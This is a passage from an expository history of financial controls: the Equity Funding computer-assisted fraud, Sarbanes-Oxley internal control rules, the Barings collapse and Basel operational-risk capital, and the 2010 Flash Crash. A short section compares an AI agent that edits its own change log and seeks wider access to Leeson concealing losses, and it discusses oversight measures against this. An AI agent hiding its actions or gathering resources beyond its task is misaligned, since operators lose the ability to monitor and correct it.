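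Raising that $90 took another 1.125 fake policies of the same size, and payments on those fell due the following year too. If no policies lapsed and there was no other source of cash, the total number of fake policies would have to more than double every year to keep up the payments. Actual growth was slower, partly because the conspirators also faked cancellations. The subsidiary's books listed $1.3 billion of fake insurance at the end of 1971 and $2.1 billion a year later, about two-thirds of all the insurance it reported.

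Staff used the computer to help with the large amount of paperwork needed to invent so many policies. They rebuilt the subsidiary's 1972 records on it to spread the false business evenly over the year. When the auditors asked for a list of all the customers' loans, staff printed the genuine loans repeatedly until the total matched the ledger. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number to hide the repetition.

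Other deceptions needed no computer. The conspirators claimed to hold $24 million of bonds that did not exist. To support the claim, they rented an office in Chicago under a name close to that of a real bank, and planned to sign the auditors' confirmation request when it arrived there. The request was late because the auditors had forgotten to post it. In early 1973 a former employee telephoned the New York insurance department and a financial analyst, and within weeks the company was bankrupt. Its bankruptcy trustee found $143 million of fictitious or inflated assets.

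### Would an ordinary audit have caught it?

The AICPA's committee concluded that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. It preferred the term "computer-assisted fraud" to "computer fraud" and recommended no new standards for computer records. It mainly suggested considering whether auditors should sometimes confirm insurance policies with policyholders, and leaving transactions between related companies to another committee already studying them.

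The profession was judging itself while civil suits over the fraud were still pending. The committee also didn't examine what Equity Funding's auditors had done, so it never showed where the customary procedures had failed. A jury convicted three of the accountants in May 1975.

Still, the details support the committee's conclusion. When Touche Ross took over, the ledger showed about $108 million of loans to customers, but the individual loans in the computer file totalled only $43 million. An auditor who independently totalled the file and compared it with the ledger would have found the $65 million gap. The committee acknowledged that normal checks might have missed some items, including $21.8 million supposedly due from two foreign shell companies. Equity Funding secretly controlled both companies, so a letter to either would have gone to the conspirators.

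### Computer auditing before and after 1973

Computer auditing was already a recognised subject when the scandal broke. The AICPA had published a book on it, Davis's *Auditing & EDP* (1968), five years earlier. EDP, or electronic data processing, was the usual term for business computing at the time. The AICPA also had a computer auditing committee in 1972–73. Touche Ross first issued its own manual in September 1972, according to the preface of its *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973).

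Practitioners had organised too. In October 1969 seven people in Los Angeles signed the papers for the Electronic Data Processing Auditors Association, now ISACA. According to ISACA's timeline, most of the board resigned in 1971 and the association came to a standstill, then re-formed in 1972. Its first conference and its journal both date from 1973, the year of the Equity Funding scandal, but the association was already running again by then, so it is hard to tell whether the scandal contributed to either.

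The AICPA's *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974) was the first American auditing standard on computer processing. It required auditors to consider computer processing when they evaluated a client's accounting controls. It distinguished general controls, such as who may change a program, from application controls, such as a check that the payroll program rejects an employee number that doesn't exist. Equity Funding had weak general controls, since people from outside the computer department had access to the machines, programs and files.

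The Equity Funding scandal may have sped up the standard, which followed it by less than two years, but without earlier drafts to compare, there is little evidence that it did more. The AICPA already had people working on the subject, and the committee it set up to draw lessons from the scandal saw no need for new computer standards.

Auditors changed their behaviour slowly. Flory and Cooper sent questionnaires to 500 accounting firms and practitioners in November 1973 and got 105 usable replies (21 per cent). Only 3 per cent of respondents had formally changed how they audited computer-based accounts because of Equity Funding, while 42 per cent reported informal suggestions and comments among staff. These results are a rough early reading because few people replied and the fraud had been exposed only eight months before. Companies also changed slowly. In 1977 only 15 per cent of corporations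 in one poll had a computer audit function, according to ISACA's *Computer Technology and Auditing*.

In 1984 the AICPA replaced the 1974 standard with *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements*. It reasoned that auditors should treat a client's computers like any other feature of its business that affects the audit. It therefore put computers into the general rules on planning and told auditors to consider whether they needed a specialist's help.

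In the audit of company accounts, computers had their own standard for about ten years, and then the general rules covered them again. Computer auditing kept growing as a specialism outside that field. The practitioners' association published its first control objectives in 1975, introduced a professional certificate in 1978, and had 135,000 members by 2019. No law named computer auditing, which became an audit category largely through custom and professional training.

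### Enron, WorldCom and the Act of 2002

Enron, an energy trading company, used off-balance-sheet partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from consulting and other work, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

WorldCom, a telephone company, committed a cruder fraud. It paid other networks to carry its calls, which is an ordinary running cost, but recorded part of that cost as an investment. If a company spends $100 million on such fees and spreads the expense over ten years, as it would for equipment, only $10 million is deducted from the first year's profit, which is then overstated by $90 million. WorldCom's internal auditors found the false entries. The company disclosed $3.8 billion of them in June 2002, and the known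 total later grew much larger.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that July. The House had approved a first bill in April, and a Senate committee had approved a stronger one on 18 June, a week before WorldCom's disclosure. The full Senate then passed the stronger bill 97–0. As with the *Moselle* explosion in 1838, the second disaster seems to have overcome resistance to an existing bill. This is some evidence against critics' claim that the Act was a product of panic.

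Many of the ideas were also older than Enron. Congress's audit agency, the GAO (1996), had already reviewed more than two decades of recommendations for improving audits and the issues they had left unresolved.

### Who must do what

Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify, with each annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They must also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. They must tell the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by people with an important role in them. Section 906 sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for an officer who wilfully certifies a false report.

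This made ignorance a weaker excuse. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, had told Congress that he was not an accountant.

Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and to publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine the controls and report on them too. Congress had already required companies to keep adequate accounting controls in 1977, in response to revelations of corporate bribery and secret political payments. A 1991 banking law then required large banks to report on their controls and have an auditor examine the report. Section 404 extended this arrangement to companies with publicly traded securities.

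Internal control over financial reporting now meets all five tests for a distinct governance category. It has a written definition, and named people are responsible for it and must keep evidence for their assessment. The auditor examines it, and officers and companies face penalties if they don't comply. Most of these parts existed in 2001, but nobody had combined them for most listed companies.

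The Act also changed the relationship between companies and auditors. Section 301 made a listed company's audit committee of independent directors responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the auditor. Section 201 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and taking over the internal audit. Other sections require the lead audit partner to step aside after five years. They also require an audit firm to wait a year before auditing a company whose top finance officers came from its audit team.

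The last piece was a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Audit firms must register with it to audit public companies. The board sets auditing standards, which the AICPA had done until then, and can fine or bar firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and the smaller ones at least every three years. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for this, so the board doesn't depend on the firms it inspects.

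Companies still pay their auditors, though the audit committee now chooses them. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Accounting's Big Lie* that the Act left auditing's "fundamental problem intact". An independent committee offers some protection against a chief executive who wants a compliant auditor, but it is a weaker remedy than the one Congress chose for steamboats in 1852, when it put inspectors on public salaries.

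### A control, its test and a material weakness

Suppose a manufacturer earns $40 million a year before tax. It spends money on repairs, which count against this year's profit, and on new machinery, whose cost it spreads over many years. Someone could raise this year's profit by reclassifying repairs as machinery, which is close to what WorldCom did. As a control, the company requires a manager in another department to approve every such reclassification before it enters the ledger, with the work order attached.

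The auditor first assesses the control's design by asking whether a manager who followed the rule would notice a mislabelled repair. The auditor then checks whether people follow the rule. Say the company made 400 of these entries during the year, worth $30 million in total. The auditor picks 25 at random and looks for the approval, its date and the work order. Three of the 25, or 12 per cent, have no approval. If the sample is typical, roughly $3.6 million of entries went into the ledger without approval.

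Auditors often treat an error of about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as material, meaning large enough to matter to investors. Here that is $2 million. A material weakness is a deficiency in control, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. The $3.6 million left unchecked is above the $2 million threshold, so this looks like a material weakness.

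The company might reply that its finance director reviews every entry above $50,000 at the end of each month. The auditor would then test that review, and if it works well, the problem may be less serious. If the review doesn't work well and the company hasn't fixed the approvals by the end of the year, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on its internal control. This is true even if no one finds a mislabelled repair, because the opinion depends on what the controls could let through. The auditor can still approve the accounts after checking the entries directly.

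If 10 per cent of all entries had skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would still miss them all about 7 per cent of the time (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07). Whatever the sample size, a finance chief who can order staff to approve an entry can defeat the control, and at WorldCom senior finance executives directed the false entries. Price Waterhouse's point about collusion in 1940 was therefore valid, although it was a poor excuse for that particular audit.

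### What section 404 costs and what it buys

In 2003 the SEC estimated that management's part of section 404 would cost each company an average of $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee, but actual costs were far higher. The board's first standard, which took effect in 2004, led auditors to test many minor controls. It also required them to give opinions on both management's assessment and the controls themselves.

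The board replaced it in 2007 with Auditing Standard No. 5. Auditors now start from the accounts, identify where a material misstatement could plausibly arise, and concentrate on the controls that address that risk. They can rely more on work by the company's own staff, and they no longer give a separate opinion on management's assessment. They are also required to scale the audit to the company's size and complexity.

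The SEC surveyed companies about the change and published the results in 2009. Among companies subject to both parts of section 404, the average annual compliance cost fell 19 per cent, from $2.87 million before the revision to $2.33 million after it. Companies were also gaining experience with compliance, so the fall was not due entirely to the new standard.

Much of the work is a fixed cost, so the burden on small companies is heavier than averages suggest. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the threshold at which the requirement first applied, $75 million of shares in public hands. These companies are otherwise much alike, so differences between them are probably due to the rule. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests better accounts, but they paid higher audit fees and, on balance, lost market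 value. This is good evidence about small companies in the expensive early years, but limited evidence about large ones or about audits under the 2007 standard.

In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) took a less favourable view of exempting small companies. They estimated how many exempt companies had reported effective controls when their controls were probably ineffective. Exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but the researchers estimated that unfixed weaknesses lowered earnings by $719 million and that $935 million of falls in market value were delayed.

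The last two figures shouldn't simply be added, because a delayed fall in a share price mostly moves money from people who buy too early to people who sell in time, whereas lost earnings make the company's owners poorer overall. Both figures also depend on the researchers' estimate of which companies had misreported. Even so, the estimated loss of earnings alone is almost twice the saving in fees.

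Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act in *SOX after Ten Years*. They found that financial reporting appeared to have improved and compliance costs had fallen over time, but the evidence linking the improvement to the Act was weak. They considered the research inconclusive on whether the Act had done more good than harm, partly because most of the Act took effect for all public companies at about the same time, leaving few unaffected companies for comparison.

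Congress and the SEC have nevertheless kept narrowing the auditor's role. In 2010, after several postponements for small companies, Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million and less than $700 million of publicly held shares. These companies are exempt only from 404(b), so their managers must still assess the controls and their officers must still certify the accounts.

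### The oversight board in 2026

The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its budget and standards. A 2010 Supreme Court decision upheld the board's existence but allowed the SEC to remove members without showing cause. SEC chairs of both parties have since changed the board's membership, as Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* recounts. Jay Clayton installed five new members in 2017 as terms expired, and Gary Gensler dismissed the board's chair in 2021.

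The latest overhaul began in July 2025, when the board's chair, Erica Williams, stepped down at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair's Departure Opens Door to Oversight Reforms* (2025) reports that she left after months of debate over the board's future. The House of Representatives had voted in May to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC, but the provision failed in the Senate.

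In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members to the PCAOB, including Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, as chairman. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026) reports that George Botic, the acting chair, kept his seat for continuity. The SEC also approved a 2026 PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 per cent less than in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* reports that the fees that fund most of the budget fell by 18.4 per cent and the chairman's salary fell by 52 per cent, to about $323,000.

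In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) called the budget cuts an initial step in returning the board to its core mission. A smaller budget need not make inspections worse if the board was spending money on things that did little for audit quality. But the board depends on the SEC for its members and money, so it can become stricter or more lenient without any change to the Act. The requirements for officers' certificates and internal control reports are harder to change because Congress wrote them into the Act.

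## The Barings collapse and operational risk

To prevent fraud, companies usually have one person make a deal and another record it, so that neither can hide a loss alone. At the Singapore futures office of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, Nick Leeson managed both trading and record-keeping. By the time Barings went into administration on 26 February 1995, he had lost £827 million on trades his employers knew nothing about. Supervisors now class such a loss as operational risk, a category that barely existed in 1995, and require banks to hold capital against it.

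### How Leeson hid the losses

Leeson's authorised job was arbitrage, profiting from price differences between markets. His office traded Nikkei futures, which are contracts that gain or lose value as the Nikkei index of Japanese shares moves. If the same contract cost slightly less in Singapore than in Osaka, he could buy in Singapore and sell in Osaka. The two positions cancelled out whichever way the index went, so managers in London thought the business carried almost no risk.

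In fact he was betting on the direction of the market. In July 1992 he opened an account numbered 88888, according to *Collapse of Barings*, a history from Singapore's National Library Board. The account was meant for trades that inexperienced staff had made by mistake, but Leeson used it for his own unauthorised trades. By early 1995 he had bought Nikkei futures and sold options that would lose money if the index moved sharply. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January and the Nikkei fell. Leeson kept raising his bets in the hope of a rebound.

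Futures exchanges make traders cover their losses in cash as they arise, through payments called margin. Leeson therefore needed more and more money, and Barings' London office sent it. Because he also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades, he could alter the records, and the London office generally believed it was lending to clients.

The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, according to the Chancellor of the Exchequer's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) notes that Barings had about £350 million of capital at that point and might still have survived. The loss then roughly quadrupled in two months, and a quarter of the final total came on a single day. Closing the remaining trades brought the loss to £927 million.

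### The warnings

In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" in Leeson's hands, as the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. They recommended taking the back office away from him. Barings left him in charge because of his experience and his apparent profits. At one point managers acknowledged that his arbitrage produced over 60 per cent of the bank's worldwide derivatives revenue, which was strange because the trading supposedly involved no risk.

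Other figures should have worried Barings' managers in London. The bank was apparently lending clients more than £300 million to trade with, but held only about £31 million of their collateral. Its credit committee never formally reviewed the loans, and nobody compared the Singapore subsidiary's requests for cash with any known trading position. The subsidiary's external auditor, Coopers & Lybrand in Singapore, considered its controls satisfactory for 1994. Seven years later, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made such opinions a separate duty for auditors in the United States.

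On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings about a $100 million margin shortfall in account 88888, according to The Independent. An auditor found a discrepancy the same month, which Leeson explained with an invented deal and a doctored payment statement. On 13 February the head of group risk control dismissed the $75 million discrepancy as an "operational error". Ten days later a settlements clerk questioned Leeson's figures, and Leeson left the office and fled the country.

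The Independent reported that inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister thought Barings could probably have averted collapse until February, because the losses at the end of January were only a quarter of the eventual total. So even a control that took effect late could have saved the bank. Britain's official inquiry, by the Board of Banking Supervision, blamed a failure of controls and confused management rather than the complexity of the trades.

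The board saw no need for a fundamental change to British regulation, though the Bank of England, which then supervised banks, accepted 17 recommendations for improving its supervision. *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* objects that the Bank's own governor chaired the inquiry, but the board's independent members reviewed the regulators' role separately, with a team from outside the Bank. In Parliament, Gordon Brown, then in opposition, asked for a review of whether a new commission should take over banking supervision. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, dismissed this as moving "a lot of brass plates about". Brown became Chancellor in 1997 and promptly announced that supervision would leave the Bank. Barings was at most part of the reason, since he had listed two earlier bank failures alongside it in 1995.

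Singapore changed its law much faster. An amendment that required futures traders to hold licences, and let the authorities monitor them more closely, took effect on 1 April 1995, five weeks after the collapse. The National Library Board attributes the amendment to the collapse, though the speed suggests that officials may already have been drafting some of the text. The amendment extended existing futures regulation and created no new category.

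### Why the loss was neither credit risk nor market risk

Bank supervisors in 1995 worked mainly with two measured risks. Credit risk is the chance that a borrower won't repay, and market risk is the chance that prices will move against whatever the bank holds. Leeson lost the money because prices moved, but even a perfect market risk model would have shown London only a small risk. Such a model starts from a list of the bank's positions, and Leeson's real positions were not on the list that London saw.

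Credit risk did not describe the failure any better. London's records showed loans to clients, but no client owed the money. Barings failed because one person controlled both the trades and the records of them, and neither calculation covered that risk.

Supervisors care about these labels because the amount of capital a bank needs depends on them. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The Basel Committee's 1988 accord required capital of at least 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted for risk, so an ordinary £100 million loan to a company needed £8 million. Power finds no better rationale for 8 per cent than that it roughly matched what most banks already did. From 1996 the committee let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed for market risk.

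### How a leftover label became a category

Operational risk had a name before Barings collapsed. An American committee on internal control used the term "operations risk" in 1991, four years earlier, though few bankers took it up. Power describes operational risk in this period as a residual, whatever remained after a bank had dealt with credit and market risk. He looked at the annual reports of ten large banks and found that only two had mentioned it before 1998.

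The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk Management* (1998) reports on interviews its staff held with about 30 major banks. The banks had no agreed definition of operational risk, and many used the term for any risk that was neither credit nor market risk. Only about half had a manager responsible for measuring and monitoring it. Most thought it was too early for supervisors to require particular methods of measurement, and wanted supervisors to encourage better management instead.

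The committee went ahead anyway, and in June 1999 it published the proposals that became known as Basel II. The 8 per cent capital requirement had implicitly covered fraud, fires and computer failures as well as bad loans. Basel II would let sophisticated banks measure credit risk more precisely and hold less capital against it, which would remove this hidden margin. The committee wanted a separate charge for operational risk partly to restore that margin, a reason that had little to do with rogue traders. In a sceptical paper, *Operational Risk* (2001), Goodhart, an economist at the London School of Economics, called the new emphasis on operational risk partly "a smoke-screen" for this purpose.

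Power adds that internal auditors, lawyers and computer security staff had a professional motive for supporting the new category of operational risk. They had little standing in banks in the 1980s, and a category that covered their work gave them a claim on senior managers' attention. Conferences, books and a weekly newsletter followed, along with a new job title, operational risk manager. All these professionals had good reason to keep telling the story of Barings.

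Power explains persuasively where the capital charge came from, but he explains less well why the term "operational risk", which had existed since 1991, spread only after 1995. The scandals at Barings and Daiwa could well have made bankers more willing to listen. The 1998 paper names neither bank, but its opening description of operational risk includes dealers who exceed their authority. Power's evidence from ten annual reports, which he calls a non-systematic sample, is not enough to separate the influence of the scandals from that of the committee.

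### What the definition covers

The Basel Committee published the final text of Basel II in 2004. The committee has no legal authority over banks, so its rules become binding only when national authorities adopt them. Its chapter *Operational Risk* defines the subject as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

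Operational losses include the expense of compensating customers after a bank's payment system crashes and the damage from a flood in its basement. They exclude strategic losses, such as those from opening branches in a country where there is no demand for them. They also exclude reputational losses, such as the business lost when customers leave after reading about a scandal, although a fine for the same scandal does count.

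An earlier consultation draft (Basel Committee, 2001) already limited the charge to operational risk because the remaining risks were too hard to measure. That draft covered "direct or indirect" loss, but the final version dropped those words. Some critics had complained that nobody could say where an indirect loss ended.

### The simplest rule, with numbers

Basel II offered three ways to calculate the capital. The Basel Committee's *Basic indicator approach* sets out the simplest, which takes 15 per cent of a bank's average positive gross income over the previous three years:

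capital = 15% × (sum of positive annual gross income ÷ number of positive years)

Suppose a bank has gross income of £400 million in the first year, minus £100 million in the second and £600 million in the third. It leaves out the negative year and averages the other two, which gives £500 million. The capital requirement is 15 per cent of that, or £75 million. If the bank had counted the negative year as zero and divided by three, the requirement would have been £50 million.

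Gross income here means net interest plus other net income, before the bank deducts its running costs or provisions for bad loans. A bank that doubles its spending on controls therefore gets no reduction in its requirement. If a trader reports false profits, the requirement rises slightly, which is at least the right direction.

The committee chose 15 per cent to produce the total capital it wanted across the industry, and did not derive it from the likely size of losses. A bank would have needed average gross income of about £5.5 billion to cover a loss of £827 million under this rule, and Barings was far too small for the rule to have saved it.

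The second method applied different percentages to different lines of business. The third, the advanced measurement approaches, let banks use their own models.

### Banks' own models

The 2001 consultation proposed an early form of modelling. A bank would estimate the size of an activity, the chance of something going wrong and the share of the money lost each time, then multiply the three to get its expected loss. For example, if a bank handles £10 billion of payments a year, one payment in 10,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is 5 per cent of the payment, the expected loss is £10 billion × 0.0001 × 0.05, or £50,000 a year.

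Capital is supposed to cover unusually bad years, so supervisors would have multiplied the expected yearly loss by a factor called gamma. With a gamma of 20, purely for illustration, a bank with an expected loss of £50,000 would hold £1 million. Banks distrusted gamma because supervisors would set it, and the committee withdrew it. Under the final version of 2004, banks made their own estimates of how often losses happen and how large they are, then combined these to find the yearly loss that should be exceeded only once in a thousand years.

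Estimating that figure requires a lot of data on rare disasters, which hardly any bank had. In *The complete history of operational risk regulation (abridged)*, Haas recalls asking a specialist in 2001 about modelling operational risk and being told, "Hahaha, that can never be done".

In March 2016 the committee proposed abolishing the models. ORX, an industry association that studies operational losses, says in its *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* that the committee wanted a better balance between simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk. The models were complex, and their results were hard to compare because two similar banks could make different assumptions about the rarest losses and arrive at very different amounts of capital. The final version of Basel III, published in December 2017, replaced all three Basel II methods with one.

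### The Basel III replacement

The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* gives the current method. It starts with a "business indicator", which measures the bank's size from its income, expenses and trading results, averaged over three years. The charge is 12 per cent of the first €1 billion, 15 per cent of the next €29 billion and 18 per cent of anything above €30 billion. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion would have a starting charge of €270 million (€120 million plus €150 million).

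The second step adjusts the €270 million requirement for the bank's own loss history. The bank multiplies its average yearly operational loss over ten years by 15 and compares the result with the €270 million. If the two are equal, which means average losses of €18 million a year, the requirement stays the same. If average losses are twice as high, at €36 million, a formula raises the requirement by only about 24 per cent, to €335 million.

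National supervisors can switch off this second step, and several have. ORX's tracker gives these dates and choices:

| Jurisdiction | New method applies from | Do past losses change the charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | July 2024 | Yes |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| Switzerland | January 2025 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |

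American regulators are still deciding. In March 2026 they withdrew a disputed 2023 plan and proposed a new one, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes's *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) reports that the new proposal gives no deadline, and banks' risk teams find it hard to get money for a project without one. Clancy's *Foreign banks can swerve US Basel op risk capital charges* (2026) reports that the proposal would also let banks in the two lower categories of large bank opt out of the new regime.

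Where supervisors have adopted these rules, operational risk meets all five tests for a distinct governance category. It has a written definition, and the bank is the duty-holder. Banks above the €1 billion threshold must keep ten years of loss data, which auditors check and supervisors review. A bank with poor records may have to hold more capital.

### The objections, and what supervisors replied

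An early complaint was that operational risk had vague boundaries, and the Basel definition settled only some of them. If a payment fails because of a clerical mistake and the other party then goes bankrupt, the loss is arguably both an operational loss and a credit loss. Goodhart reproduces a magazine's list of 21 major operational losses from 1974 to 1998, and three of them are labeled strategic failures, a category the Basel definition excludes. The Basel Committee admitted that it was often unclear how to classify a loss, and responded with more detailed guidance. The current rules list seven types of event, with examples of each.

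The scarcity of data was harder to fix. In one early survey, 30 institutions reported €2.6 billion of losses over three years, and the committee's own group warned against drawing broad conclusions, according to American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk*. A single loss the size of Barings's would have changed the total substantially. Banks tried pooling their records, but a model built on other banks' losses is less informative about the bank using it. Past losses also predict future losses less well if a bank fixes the weakness that caused them.

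Charging departments for losses can even make the records worse. A department whose mistakes raise its capital charge has a reason to hide them or blame them on bad luck in the market. It has even less reason to report a near miss, an event that could easily have caused a loss but didn't. Power points out that staff lawyers have the opposite incentive, since every near miss they report makes their work look more important.

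Some practitioners worried about false precision. Power quotes one who suggested that relying on a single number "may itself be an operational risk". He also mentions "Aiming for a Single Metric", an article by Enron's risk officer that appeared ten months before Enron's bankruptcy. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which now supervises banks, has since accepted much of this criticism. It leaves past losses out of the formula because rare disasters are poor predictors of other rare disasters, and it prefers to use its own judgment to set extra capital for individual banks.

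Goodhart objected mainly that capital does little to stop fraud, since it covers losses after they happen. Requiring more capital might even encourage fraud, because a bank may take more risks to maintain its return on that capital. He also doubted that operational losses threatened other banks. When Leeson's bets failed, nobody could tell which other bank might have a trader like him, so depositors had no particular bank to run from. Barings' own losses fell mainly on its shareholders, managers and bondholders. Goodhart wanted regulators to look at pay instead, and endorsed advice to reward managers who uncover weak controls.

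The Barings collapse supports his argument about pay. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed £102 million of pre-tax profit after it set aside the same amount for bonuses, but Leeson's hidden losses for the year were £185 million. Managers who questioned Leeson's results would have put their own bonuses at risk.

The supervisors' best reply is that Basel II, besides setting capital requirements, made them assess each bank's internal controls and barred banks with weak controls from using the advanced methods. The committee argued that good controls would reduce later losses. This is reasonable for frequent small losses such as card fraud, but less convincing for a bank with a trader who is hiding losses, because the record looks excellent until he is caught. Goodhart had also said that if supervisors just wanted more capital, they should say so and impose a simple add-on. In the countries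 that ignore past losses, the capital charge now depends almost entirely on the size of the business, which is close to what he suggested.

### Rogue traders after Basel II

In January 2008, as European banks were adopting the advanced parts of Basel II, the French bank Société Générale announced that unauthorised trading by Jérôme Kerviel had cost it €4.9 billion. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion through unauthorised trading by Kweku Adoboli in London. Both men had worked in trade support before they became traders, and both entered fictitious deals that seemed to cancel out their real bets, though neither ran his own back office as Leeson had. Société Générale's controls had produced dozens of alerts about Kerviel, but staff accepted his explanations.

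These cases show that the new category did not end rogue trading, and that separating duties can fail when the trader knows how the checks work. We can't tell from them whether such losses became rarer, because nobody knows how many frauds the improved controls prevented. Both banks survived, but they were far larger than Barings, so the operational risk charge should not get much of the credit.

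### Leeson and AI agents

An AI agent that can change a company's database and also edit the log of changes is in much the same position as Leeson. Like the sealed pressure recorders on steamboats, the log should be kept where the agent can't alter it, and somebody should compare it with outside evidence such as a customer's records. Barings also shows why operators should pay attention to requests for resources. Leeson could not have continued without London's cash, and when an agent requests wider access or a larger budget, its operator has a similar chance to ask why the agent needs it.

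A bank would already count harm from an AI agent as an operational loss, but probably not of the same type as Leeson's. The Basel rules class unauthorised trades as internal fraud, which covers acts "of a type intended to" defraud or get round company policy and requires at least one internal party. It is unclear whether software can be a party or have intent under this definition. A bank could more easily file the loss under "model / system misoperation", which is grouped with data entry errors and missed deadlines. The capital formula treats both types alike, but an investigator who sees the loss filed as a system error may not look for a pattern of concealment.

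Deterrence also works differently for AI agents. Leeson went to prison, and the managers responsible for him lost their jobs. An agent has no salary to cut, so penalties can influence only the people who build, deploy or supervise it. Those people can at least test an agent many times in advance, which Barings could not do with Leeson.

Goodhart's argument about contagion also fails for AI agents. Leeson's fraud was not evidence about traders elsewhere, but many companies may run agents built on the same model, so a fault that appears at one bank could be present at every bank using that model. Software can also lose money faster than people can intervene, as automated trading failures have shown. A capital charge based on each bank's own past losses would not rise at the other banks until they had lost money too.

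## Trading software failures and rules for automated trading

Leeson took more than two years to lose £827 million. In August 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

By then computers handled most trading in American shares and futures. A trading algorithm is a program that decides some of an order's details, such as its price, size or timing. An investor with a large holding to sell might use one to split the sale into small orders, since a single huge order would push the price down. High-frequency traders use algorithms to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and rarely hold anything for long.

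Two federal agencies regulate these markets, the SEC for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. They jointly investigated a 2010 crash in both markets but ended up with very different rules for automated trading.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because investors worried about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so selling it is a quick way to reduce the risk from a falling market.

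The two agencies' staffs published preliminary findings within two weeks and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They found that Waddell & Reed's algorithm was programmed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first but soon began reselling them, often to one another. This raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported.

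If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If traders then raised the next minute's volume to 200,000 by passing the same contracts back and forth, the algorithm would try to sell 18,000, even though no new buyer had arrived.

The E-mini lost nearly 5 per cent in about three and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. Prices began rising almost immediately afterwards and were back at their earlier level by 2:55, according to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

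The crash also disrupted trading in individual shares. Many automated traders stopped quoting prices, and some orders could be filled only against placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. The consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and was back at $39.51 a minute later, while Apple traded at almost $100,000 at one point. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

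### The dispute over its cause

FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that Waddell & Reed said its sales were only 1 per cent of that day's E-mini volume, and that the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), described the sales as genuine hedging and said its markets had functioned properly. Both companies had reputations to protect, and a share of the whole day's volume is a poor measure of how many buyers were left at 2:45.

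In a June 2010 survey, over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to that day's volatility. A different study also called *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) used records of who made each E-mini trade to test whether high-frequency traders were to blame. According to slides on an earlier version, these traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days and did not cause the crash. They could still have made it worse, because a strategy that is harmless on a normal day may drain liquidity from a market that is short of buyers.

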